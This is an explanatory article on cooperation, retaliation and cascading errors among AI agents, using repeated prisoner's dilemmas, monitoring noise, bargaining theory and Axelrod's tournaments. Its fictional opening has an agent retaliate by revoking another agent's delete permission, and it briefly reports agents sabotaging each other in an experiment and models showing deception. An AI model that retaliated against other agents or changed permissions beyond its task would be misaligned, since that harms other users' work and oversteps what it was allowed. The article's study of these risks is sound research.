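# Cooperation, retaliation and cascading failures among AI agents with imperfect information

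## What agents can and cannot know about each other

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most agents now run on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they increasingly work alongside agents acting for other people. Two agents might share a codebase, where one user wants old files cleared out and the other wants a report built on data in some of those files. The first agent deletes a folder that looks unused. The second finds its data missing, sees in the log that another account removed it, and concludes that somebody is obstructing its work. It restores the folder and revokes the other account's permission to delete files. Now the first agent cannot do its job either, and it has better grounds for suspecting an attack than the second agent had.

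The case is fictional, but agents already work in situations like it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) cites products that let several people's agents fill a shared food order or work in a team's chat channels. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which three agents with conflicting orders on a shared server ended up sabotaging each other.

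The agent that lost its data could see that the folder was gone, but it didn't know whether the other agent had meant to get in its way, what that agent's user had asked for, or how that agent would respond to a lockout. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for these gaps in knowledge.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

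The standard model of a choice between cooperation and conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect, which means taking an advantage at the other's expense. With the usual numbers the payoffs are these, A's first and B's second:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

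A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A earns 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A earns 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

Repeating the game with the same players changes the result, because a move today can be rewarded or punished later. A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history of play. One such strategy, called the grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round. Suppose both players follow it, and after each round there is a probability *p* of another. A player who defects gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later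 round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so defection brings no net gain as long as 2*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 2, which means *p* is at least one half.

That is a cooperative equilibrium, in which the players mostly cooperate because defection would bring punishment. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any value of *p*, since neither gains by cooperating alone. A retaliatory equilibrium is an equilibrium, or a lasting phase of one, in which the players mostly punish each other. Under the grim trigger, a single defection is enough to start such a phase. A pair of agents earning 3 points a round and a pair earning 1 face the same payoffs and differ only in their history and expectations.

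This works only if the game is open-ended. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), players will defect from the start if they know which round is the last, know that the other knows it, and so on through enough levels. Nothing can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The paper adds that reaching a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than keeping one. Agents that already cooperate can draw on experience, whereas agents stuck in conflict must imagine the better arrangement together or find it by chance.

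### Three kinds of ignorance

So far, each player has seen what the other did and known the other's goal. In practice, agents often know neither what another agent did nor what goal its instructions and training lead it to pursue.

Under imperfect monitoring, an agent sees only a noisy signal of what the other did, such as a log entry or a test that suddenly fails. Incomplete information means that an agent does not know the other's aims or payoffs, which can cause harm even when their interests do not conflict. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem and would like company, while the other is happy with any problem as long as they work together. If the second researcher does not know the first's preference, they may end up working on different problems, which leaves both worse off.

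An agent may also not know the other's strategy, even if it has a perfect record of the other's moves and fully knows its aims. Twenty rounds of mutual cooperation are consistent with an agent that always cooperates, one that plays tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) and one that follows the grim trigger. These strategies differ in play only after somebody defects, when it may be too late for the information to help. Dafoe and colleagues argue that an agent would need to know only the other's strategy to find and sustain cooperation. But agents can't see each other's strategies, the number of possible strategies is enormous, and agents can gain by misrepresenting their own. So an agent usually has to work from guesses about the other's aims and beliefs.

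Each gap needs its own repair. A flawless log would have told the agents in the codebase who deleted what, and nothing about why.

Game theorists use "imperfect information" more narrowly than most people do. For them, a game has perfect information if every player, at each turn, knows all the moves so far, as in chess. Poker lacks it because players cannot see each other's cards. Not knowing another player's payoffs is a separate matter, since an agent may see every move another makes without knowing its aims. By the strict definition, even a prisoner's dilemma with perfect records is a game of imperfect information, because both players choose at once. In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi joined the two ideas by treating hidden aims as the result of a hidden opening move, in which chance assigns each player a "type". The everyday sense, which covers any missing knowledge about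 the other side, suits AI agents better because they can easily be ignorant of each other's earlier moves, current choices and aims all at once.

### Errors, spirals and cascades

An agent makes an execution error when its action differs from what it intended. For example, it means to delete one folder but uses the wrong path and deletes another. An agent makes a perception error when it misreads an action that another agent carried out as intended, such as taking a moved folder for a deleted one. After an execution error, both agents can usually find the deletion in the log, and the agent at fault can correct it. After a perception error, the suspected agent has no reason to think anything is wrong, so punishment looks to it like an unprovoked attack.

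Misattribution is the further step of mistaking an accident, an error or a conflicting order for hostile intent. An agent can make this mistake even when it is right about what happened. In the opening example, the folder really was gone, and the agent that lost it was wrong only about why.

Under the grim trigger, one misread move cuts both players' payoffs from 3 points a round to 1 for the rest of the game. This is an extreme case of a retaliation spiral, a run of mutual punishments between the same agents that starts from one act, real or misread. In an error cascade, by contrast, one agent's mistake spreads through others that rely on it or copy it. This can happen even in a team whose members share one goal and trust each other, and their trust makes the error spread faster.

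Retaliation spirals and error cascades also call for opposite responses. Giving the other agent the benefit of the doubt damps a retaliation spiral, but an error cascade stops only when some agent doubts what it hears. The two can combine when a false report that one agent is hostile spreads through a group and leads agents that never dealt with the accused agent to punish it.

### From cooperative AI to multi-agent risk

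In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed "cooperative AI" as a field of AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Researchers on multi-agent systems had already worked on parts of it for decades. Dafoe and colleagues argued that machine learning had concentrated too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. As a rough check, they sorted citations by keyword and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

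They also distinguished the field from alignment, the problem of making an agent's aims match what its user intends. Cooperative AI takes the aims as given and studies agents that serve different people. The distinction matters in the codebase example because both agents did what their users had asked and still came into conflict.

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in this field, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. It distinguishes three failure modes, one of which is miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to act together. In a small test, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which had drivers yield to emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with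 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the training built in the clash, the rate does not indicate how often such failures would occur in real traffic, but the test does show that agents can share a goal and still fail to coordinate.

Conflict here means a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ. It includes any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, so two players who quietly defect for 1 point each are in conflict. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, as when two sellers reach a cooperative equilibrium that keeps prices high for their customers. The same threat of punishment can sustain cooperation whether or not it harms outsiders.

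Hammond and colleagues then name seven risk factors behind such failures. Three matter less here: selection pressures (training and market choices that favour bad behaviour), emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security (weak points that attackers can exploit when agents interact). The other four relate directly to misread moves.

- **Information asymmetries** arise when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. They persist partly because private knowledge is worth keeping, and partly because honest disclosure is hard to believe: the seller of a sound used car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word. Hammond and colleagues therefore doubt that more capable agents will solve the problem by default.
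- **Network effects** are large changes in a group's behaviour that follow from small changes in its members or the links between them. Error cascades belong here.
- **Destabilising dynamics** appear when agents keep adapting to each other, so that each one's reaction feeds the next. A retaliation spiral is one example.
- **Commitment** is the ability to bind oneself to a course of action. An agent that could credibly promise to stop would give its opponent a reason to stop as well, but the same ability makes threats credible.

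The factors can act in sequence. A conflict may begin with an information asymmetry, escalate through destabilising dynamics and then go unresolved because the agents don't trust each other. Something close to this happened in the codebase.

When the survey appeared, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report* (2025) that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the foundation's research strategist, Anderson, reviewed three security incidents involving groups of agents and warned against treating collusion as the only danger. He thinks training agents to defer to a group makes collusion more likely, while training them to compete may lead to conflict and exploitation.

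### How AI agents differ from people

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) starts from the observation that game theorists have mostly had people in mind, or firms and states that people run. Some of their assumptions do not carry over to AI agents.

Developers can copy an agent at will, so an agent may well meet another that runs on the same model. Copies tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave their branch of a shared project the same name. An agent may therefore be able to guess another's strategy from how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents that see only a single number for how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents with access to each other's full code, even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

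However, an agent cannot reliably infer another agent's aims from their similarity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. They might settle for any flight or fight over the destination, and they will hedge while unsure of each other. Researchers also struggle to infer agents' motives from their behaviour. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that an agent may help a copy because it values the group or merely because the copy shares its goals. The two motives produce the same behaviour until the agents' interests diverge.

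An agent is also software, so another agent could in principle read its code or run it in advance to see what it would do, which is not possible with people. Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites tests in which language models that could inspect each other's programs showed deception as well as cooperation. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Perrault and Wilder regard such text as a rich and sometimes unreliable account of how a model decides.

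Errors are harder to catch because agents can act much faster than the people overseeing them. A dispute may go through many rounds of punishment before a person looks at it.

Reputation is weaker too. Anthropic writes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". Perrault and Wilder add that repeated play may do less to sustain cooperation if agents do not care about the standing of their future continuations. In the calculation above, such an agent acts as if *p* were close to zero, however often its successors will meet the same partner. The threat of punishment does not deter an agent that acts as if *p* were below one half.

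The evidence on how agents behave with imperfect information comes from very different sources. Theorists can prove which equilibria remain when moves and aims are hidden, but not which one a given pair of agents will reach. Computer tournaments and market experiments run fairly simple programs for many rounds under rules that researchers control. Laboratory games and simulated conflicts put language models in similar positions. Perrault and Wilder warn that changing how a task is framed can alter behaviour dramatically, so any one set of results may carry over poorly to new settings. Experiments on groups track how an error spreads from agent to agent. Deployed trading programs, bots and agent swarms provide evidence from situations with real stakes, but nobody can rerun an incident with one factor changed. Trials of remedies, from forgiving strategies to contracts and arbitration, test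 most directly whether agents can get out of a retaliation spiral.

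## Theory: which equilibria survive when moves and aims are hidden

### Visible moves

With the usual payoffs, the grim trigger sustains cooperation as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Game theorists usually state this condition in terms of a discount factor, δ. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. The arithmetic is the same whether later rounds count for less because the game may end early or because the player is impatient.

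Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − δ) points in total and defecting against the grim trigger 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction divides the immediate gain from defecting by the drop from the temptation payoff to the punishment payoff, so a harsher punishment would let less patient agents cooperate.

The partner must also be willing to carry out its threat. Under the grim trigger it is willing, because permanent defection is an equilibrium however patient the players are.

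Cooperation is only one of many possible results of a repeated game. Game theorists call this finding the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it, a two-player repeated game has an equilibrium that produces that pair if the players are patient enough.

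In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure at least 1 point per round by defecting, so it won't accept a lower average. Steady cooperation exceeds this minimum, giving each agent 3 points. So does an arrangement in which A always cooperates and B defects every second round, which gives B an average of 4 and A an average of 1.5. A accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. With the usual payoffs, agents too impatient for steady cooperation can still take turns exploiting each other if δ is at least 0.25.

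So even with perfect records and known aims, theory alone does not predict whether two agents will cooperate, fight or settle into a lopsided deal.

### False alarms and price wars

The best-known model of punishment with hidden moves concerns a cartel. In Green and Porter (1984), *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, several firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which drops if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

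In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more exactly balances the extra risk of setting off a price war. No firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm would gain by overproducing and blaming weak demand. Once the others have raised their output, no firm gains by holding back alone.

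In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars hold a cartel together, though many economists had taken such wars as a sign of failed attempts to form one. The firms in the model fight these wars without wrongly concluding that anyone has cheated. Likewise, when two AI agents punish each other, the punishment does not prove that either one defected, or even that either suspected the other.

The same logic applies to two agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that neither agent can tell the other's move from its own results. Both hear an alarm, which sounds in 50% of the rounds in which one of them defects and, falsely, in 5% of the rounds in which both cooperate. After any alarm they defect for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The value *V* of cooperating then satisfies

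*V* = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95*V* + 0.05 × 10).

This makes *V* about 23.8, equivalent to 2.38 points a round. An agent that defects once and then returns to the agreement gets 5 + 0.9 × (0.5*V* + 0.5 × 10), equivalent to about 2.02 points a round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but it lasts only until the first false alarm, which comes after 20 rounds on average. From then on, both agents earn 1 point a round, even though neither has defected.

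Shorter punishments do better. If the agents defect for *k* rounds after an alarm and then cooperate again, Green and Porter's formula gives

*V* = 1/(1 − δ) + (3 − 1)/(1 − δ + 0.05 × (δ − δᵏ⁺¹)).

| Punishment after an alarm | Cooperating, points per round | Defecting once, points per round | Long-run share of rounds spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 2.78 | 2.79 | not an equilibrium |
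| 4 rounds | 2.73 | 2.69 | 83% |
| 10 rounds | 2.55 | 2.34 | 67% |
| Permanent | 2.38 | 2.02 | 0% |

It takes four rounds of punishment to deter a defection, since three are just too few. Longer punishments deter more than necessary and make the agents lose more at every false alarm. Generous and contrite versions of tit for tat, discussed with the computer tournaments, are also meant to limit the damage from mistakes.

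The accuracy of the alarm matters as much as the length of the punishment. If false alarms came in 20% of cooperative rounds instead of 5%, even permanent punishment would fail to sustain cooperation in this example. Agents who cooperated would be punished so often anyway that they would have too little to lose by defecting. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) proves a general bound on the strength of players' incentives, based on their patience, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary.

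### Public and private signals

The alarm in the example does not identify who defected, so both agents are punished, and they lose points to false alarms however patient they are. Defecting gains an agent 2 points and makes an alarm 45 percentage points more likely. To deter it, each alarm must therefore reduce an agent's payoff by at least 2/0.45, or about 4.4 points. Since false alarms occur in 5% of rounds, each agent loses about 0.22 points a round. As long as the punishment hurts both agents equally, they cannot average more than about 2.78 points a round.

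A signal that helps tell the agents apart can remove this limit. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to players who see the same noisy signal. Its central condition is that, for some combinations of actions, a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another. Players who are patient enough can then reach any feasible payoffs above the floor. If the evidence points to one agent, the pair can shift some of that agent's future payoff to the other, so less of it is lost. In a shared codebase, a log that usually records the right account would help in this way, but a test failure with no trace of who caused it would not.

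All of this assumes public monitoring, in which both agents see the same signal and know that they do. They therefore start and stop punishing together, even if they are wrong about what happened. Under private monitoring, each agent has its own signal and cannot see the other's. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

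Suppose each agent in the example follows the grim trigger but has its own alarm, and the two alarms err independently. Both agents cooperate in the first round, and A's alarm sounds. If A believes that B follows the grim trigger, A knows that B cooperated and that the alarm was false. There is also a 95% chance that B heard no alarm and plans to keep cooperating. A can expect about 2.12 points a round by ignoring the alarm and about 1.69 by starting the punishment, so it ignores the alarm. But if A ignores alarms, B can defect without being punished, and the threat of punishment no longer sustains cooperation, even though the alarms are as accurate as before.

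*Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) shows that an equilibrium can fail even when players almost always receive matching signals. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the grim trigger is an equilibrium with public signals but stops being one as soon as the signals become even slightly private. The equilibria that survive have bounded recall, meaning that behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals. Two agents that look back over the last five rounds have probably seen the same five signals. Under the grim trigger, a single discrepancy long ago can leave one agent punishing while the other still cooperates. This is a reason for AI agents not to base retaliation on a permanent memory that other agents cannot read. Mailath and Morris also take their result as a reason for players to communicate.

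Mailath and Morris describe one way around the problem, which Sekiguchi published in 1997. Before play begins, each player secretly chooses at random between the grim trigger and constant defection. Because the other player may have been defecting from the start, an alarm is now evidence of defection and worth acting on.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, analysed a broader class of solutions in which each agent's strategy is a best reply whatever it believes about the signals the other has seen. The agent therefore does not need to infer what the other saw. Typically each agent randomises in a way that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. As the noise in the signals vanishes, such strategies can support the full range of folk-theorem payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in most other games.

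Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the folk theorem for almost all two-player games with private monitoring, provided that each player's signal can take enough values. The players do not need to talk to each other.

Private signals therefore do not rule out cooperation between patient agents, but it is much less certain that agents would find the strategies that sustain it. An agent that is indifferent between two actions has no reason to choose them in exactly the proportions that keep its partner indifferent too. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that small changes in how potential opponents behave upset equilibria that depend on this indifference, and that essentially none of them is evolutionarily stable.

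### Doubt that supports cooperation

Not knowing the other agent's aims can make cooperation easier. In a game with a known last round, backward reasoning leads to constant defection only if each player is certain that the other is an ordinary payoff-seeking player, certain that the other is equally certain, and so on. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt on one player's part can be enough to make cooperation possible.

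Suppose A is an ordinary player, but B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a machine that can only play tit for tat. If A defects first, B learns that A is an ordinary player, and both then reason backward from the last round and defect for the rest of the game. A would gain in one round and lose the cooperation that would have followed. So A imitates tit for tat while many rounds remain. B does best to cooperate for most of the game, because A behaves like tit for tat whether or not it is the machine.

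Kreps and colleagues calculated that, with the usual payoffs, A is certain to keep imitating tit-for-tat while more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain, where *q* is the probability B assigns to A being a tit-for-tat machine. This threshold is 62 rounds when *q* is 10% and 602 when *q* is 1%. It does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds even a *q* of 1% sustains cooperation for most of the game. The bounds are loose, and cooperation may break down much later than they suggest.

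A's act can work without deceiving B. Suppose B knows that A is an ordinary player, but A is unsure whether B knows. A still keeps up the act in the hope that B believes it, and B pretends to believe it because both profit.

This result depends on what kind of player B suspects A of being. Kreps and colleagues also considered a game in which each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until near the end is then possible, but so is defection throughout, and each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Maskin proved more generally that a long but finite game can support any of the folk-theorem payoffs if players suspect the right odd type, however small the probability of that type.

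There is some evidence that the original model is right for human players. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### Fear of attack

Doubt has the opposite effect when the suspected type is an aggressor. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

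The political scientist Robert Jervis described a slower version between states. When one country buys weapons for defence, its neighbours become less secure and arm as well, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Jervis thought that such spirals persist partly because the people in them do not understand what is happening. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that players who understand the situation perfectly can also end up in an arms race.

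In their model, two players simultaneously make a single decision about whether to arm. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every type of player likes mutual restraint best and arms only out of fear that the other will. If everyone knew this, restraint would be an equilibrium. But each player's cost of arming is private, and a few types have costs so low that they arm whatever they expect the other player to do. Types with slightly higher costs then arm because they might face one of these players. This raises the danger for types with still higher costs, so they arm too, and so on.

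A simple illustration uses four kinds of agent that meet at random:

| Kind of agent | Share of all agents | Attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked exceeds | Total share attacking once it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | always attacks | 10% |
| Nervous | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Wary | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Calm | 50% | 45% | 100% |

The aggressive agents alone make the chance of being attacked 10%, which is more than the nervous agents tolerate, so they attack too. That raises the chance to 25%, and the wary agents attack. The chance is then 50%, and the calm agents join in. Every agent ends up attacking without having misread anything or reasoned badly, although 90% of them would have held back if they had felt safe.

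If the nervous agents' threshold rises from 5% to 15%, the chain stops at once and only the aggressive 10% attack. The calm half of the population no longer attacks, even though only the nervous 15% changed. Universal attack is still an equilibrium, since any agent that expects everyone to attack will attack as well, but it is no longer the only one.

Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition for the chain to reach everyone. Let *d* be the loss from being unarmed against an armed opponent, and *F*(*c*) the share of types whose cost of arming is at most *c*. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every cost level, both players arm with certainty, however rare the truly aggressive types are. The product *F*(*c*) × *d* is the expected loss for an unarmed player with cost *c* if all the types with lower costs arm. The chain can break if types with low costs are rare enough, because a player with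 a higher cost is then unlikely to meet one.

The chain also requires distrust on both sides. If one player's cost is public, the other has much less to fear, and there can again be an equilibrium in which restraint has a probability close to one, as long as aggressive types are rare. For AI agents, this suggests that reliable knowledge of even one agent's aims could protect both.

Non-binding talk can also help. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the most peaceful types send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive, who want their opponent unarmed. The types in between send a hostile message. They care most about matching the other player's action, and a hostile message lets them do so, because both players hold back after two hostile messages and both arm after one hostile and one friendly message. After two friendly messages, only the aggressive types arm.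 Because the in-between types don't send friendly messages, the chain is broken, and the peaceful types can risk trusting a friendly message. If aggressive types are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

Talk of this kind works because the players are unsure about each other's aims. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it doesn't solve the problem when the cause is an imperfect warning system, as in Schelling's formal model. It also doesn't help in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where both players are known to gain by defecting. Two agents that accuse each other of sabotage may therefore need better logs if they are unsure what the other did, or better communication if they are unsure what the other wants.

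### Bargaining with private information

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents sometimes go to war partly because each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. This can keep them from reaching a settlement, even though fighting is so destructive that there should always be one that both prefer. Complete information is also one of the assumptions required for the Coase theorem, the proposition that rational parties who bargain freely reach the outcome with the largest total gain (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013, *Bargaining and War*).

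Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. A knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. B does not know which, and makes a single offer. A expects 60 points from a fight if it is strong and 30 if it is weak.

B could offer 60, which A would accept whether it is weak or strong, and keep 40. If B offered 30 instead, a weak A would accept, leaving B with 70, but a strong A would fight, leaving B with an expected 20. If B thinks A is equally likely to be weak or strong, offering 30 would leave B with 45 on average, more than the 40 it would keep by offering 60. So B offers 30, and half the time A fights.

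The fight wastes 20 points that a settlement would have saved. A strong A would like to announce its strength, but a weak A would announce the same thing, so B has no reason to believe it. B made no error in accepting some risk of a fight in return for a better deal whenever A turned out to be weak. Hammond and colleagues identify the same trade-off in bargaining between AI agents. Contracts or source code that the other side can read might prevent such fights by making claims believable.

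### Cooperating by different standards

In 2020 Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, published a research agenda that applied work on bargaining failure to AI systems. Bargaining can fail even when agents know each other's payoffs and both want a deal, because they may disagree about which deal is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, 2021) studies this case.

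Their simplest game has two players who each choose option B or option S:

| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match, since they earn nothing if they don't. A utilitarian standard, which maximises the total payoff, favours B, with 5 points to S's 4. An egalitarian standard, which maximises the lower payoff, favours S, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. A third standard, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, favours a shared coin toss between B and S, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If one company trains a utilitarian agent and another trains an egalitarian one, each agent may follow its own standard of cooperation, and both then earn nothing.

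If the game had been symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 on one option and 2 and 3 on the other, a fair coin toss would have satisfied every impartial standard. The disagreement can arise only if the game is asymmetric, which is likely to be common among agents that work for different users.

Such a disagreement could turn into retaliation under one of the paper's learning methods, which extends tit for tat to complex environments. The method trains one policy for cooperation and another for punishment, and the agent switches to punishment when it detects a departure from the cooperative policy. The designer chooses the standard of fairness that defines cooperation, so another agent that faithfully follows a different standard can look like a defector, even to an agent that has a perfect log of its moves.

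Stastny and colleagues found that methods of this kind, which usually produce cooperation, fail in asymmetric bargaining games when the agents' standards conflict. Giving agents a set of acceptable standards and letting them switch between these increased cooperation significantly. But an agent that accepts many standards is easier to exploit, since an opponent can insist on whichever one suits it best, while an agent that accepts only a few is more likely to end up in conflict. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental. Their experiments used small games in which the agents had full knowledge of each other's rewards, so the results do not show how often the problem would arise among deployed agents.

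### Reaching an equilibrium

The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how players reach one. Green and Porter thought their price-war equilibrium was complicated enough that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate on it, but pricing programs have since learned to punish price cuts without such an agreement.

Players can instead learn from experience, but this also has limits. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considered players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them as they play. Ideally, such players would learn to predict each other, stay open to a wide range of strategies, and consider it possible that the other is playing a best reply. Nachbar proved that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet all three conditions. Some rational players do reach equilibrium, but rationality and open-mindedness do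 not guarantee it.

Agents that run on language models may not reason in this way. They learn from human text and from rewards in training, so a model may retaliate because people in similar stories do, or forgive because its developers rewarded patience. Experiments can partly separate these possibilities. Two agents that reasoned as the theorems assume would not cooperate in a one-shot game, and could not cooperate steadily in a repeated game with δ below 0.5. If agents keep cooperating in those conditions, something other than the threat of punishment is sustaining their cooperation.

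## Computer tournaments: how one misread move starts a cycle of retaliation

Theorems show which strategies can form an equilibrium, but not how well a strategy performs against a mix of opponents. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments to find out. He invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won.

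Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It also won the second, which had 63 entries, even though the entrants knew it was the program to beat. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, and returning to cooperation as soon as the other player does.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It plays much like tit for tat but has extra rules for breaking out of alternating or mutual defection. There was little need for those rules in the original tournament, because every move was carried out as programmed.

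### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

The documentation for a software library that runs such tournaments, Axelrod-Python's *Include noise*, has an example of what happens when moves can go wrong. Two tit-for-tat players meet, and each makes one execution error:

| Round | A | B | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 4 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
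| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 7 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 8 | defects | defects by mistake | 1, 1 |
| 9 onwards | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

In round 5, A copies B's cooperation and B copies A's defection. In round 6 they swap roles, and they would keep swapping forever, each averaging 2.5 points a round. But then B defects by mistake in a round when it was due to cooperate. Both players now have a defection to copy, and their income drops to 1 point a round each.

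A perception error has the same effect. If A had misread B's cooperation in round 3 as a defection, A would have defected on purpose in round 4, and the rest of the table would be unchanged.

Further errors can also restore some or all of the lost cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both players cooperate in that round and continue to do so. If both players are defecting and one cooperates by mistake, they go back to taking turns defecting.

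### Why the error rate hardly matters

The pair therefore moves between three phases: cooperation, alternation and mutual defection. When errors are rare, any single slip ends the current phase. A slip during cooperation or mutual defection always leads to alternation, and a slip during alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the other two. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection. Since each player is the one defecting in half of the alternating rounds, all four outcomes in the payoff table are equally common, and the average payoff is

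(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

This result is exactly the same for any error rate above zero and below 100%. Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would also average 2.25. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise (random errors).

A lower error rate only delays the decline. A copies B's last move, which was itself a copy of A's move before that. If each copy goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance that a player cooperates in round *n* is ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ, which falls towards one half. With errors in 1% of moves, two tit-for-tat players can each expect 2.58 points in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. With errors in 0.1% of moves, the same decline takes about ten times as many rounds, which would take two people a long time to play but may take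 two programs very little.

### Generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it forgives a defection with a fixed probability *g*. If A slips, B may forgive the defection. If B retaliates instead, A may forgive that, and so on until one of them does. When *g* is one third, a slip leads to two retaliations on average. With a 1% error rate, two such players average 2.97 points a round.

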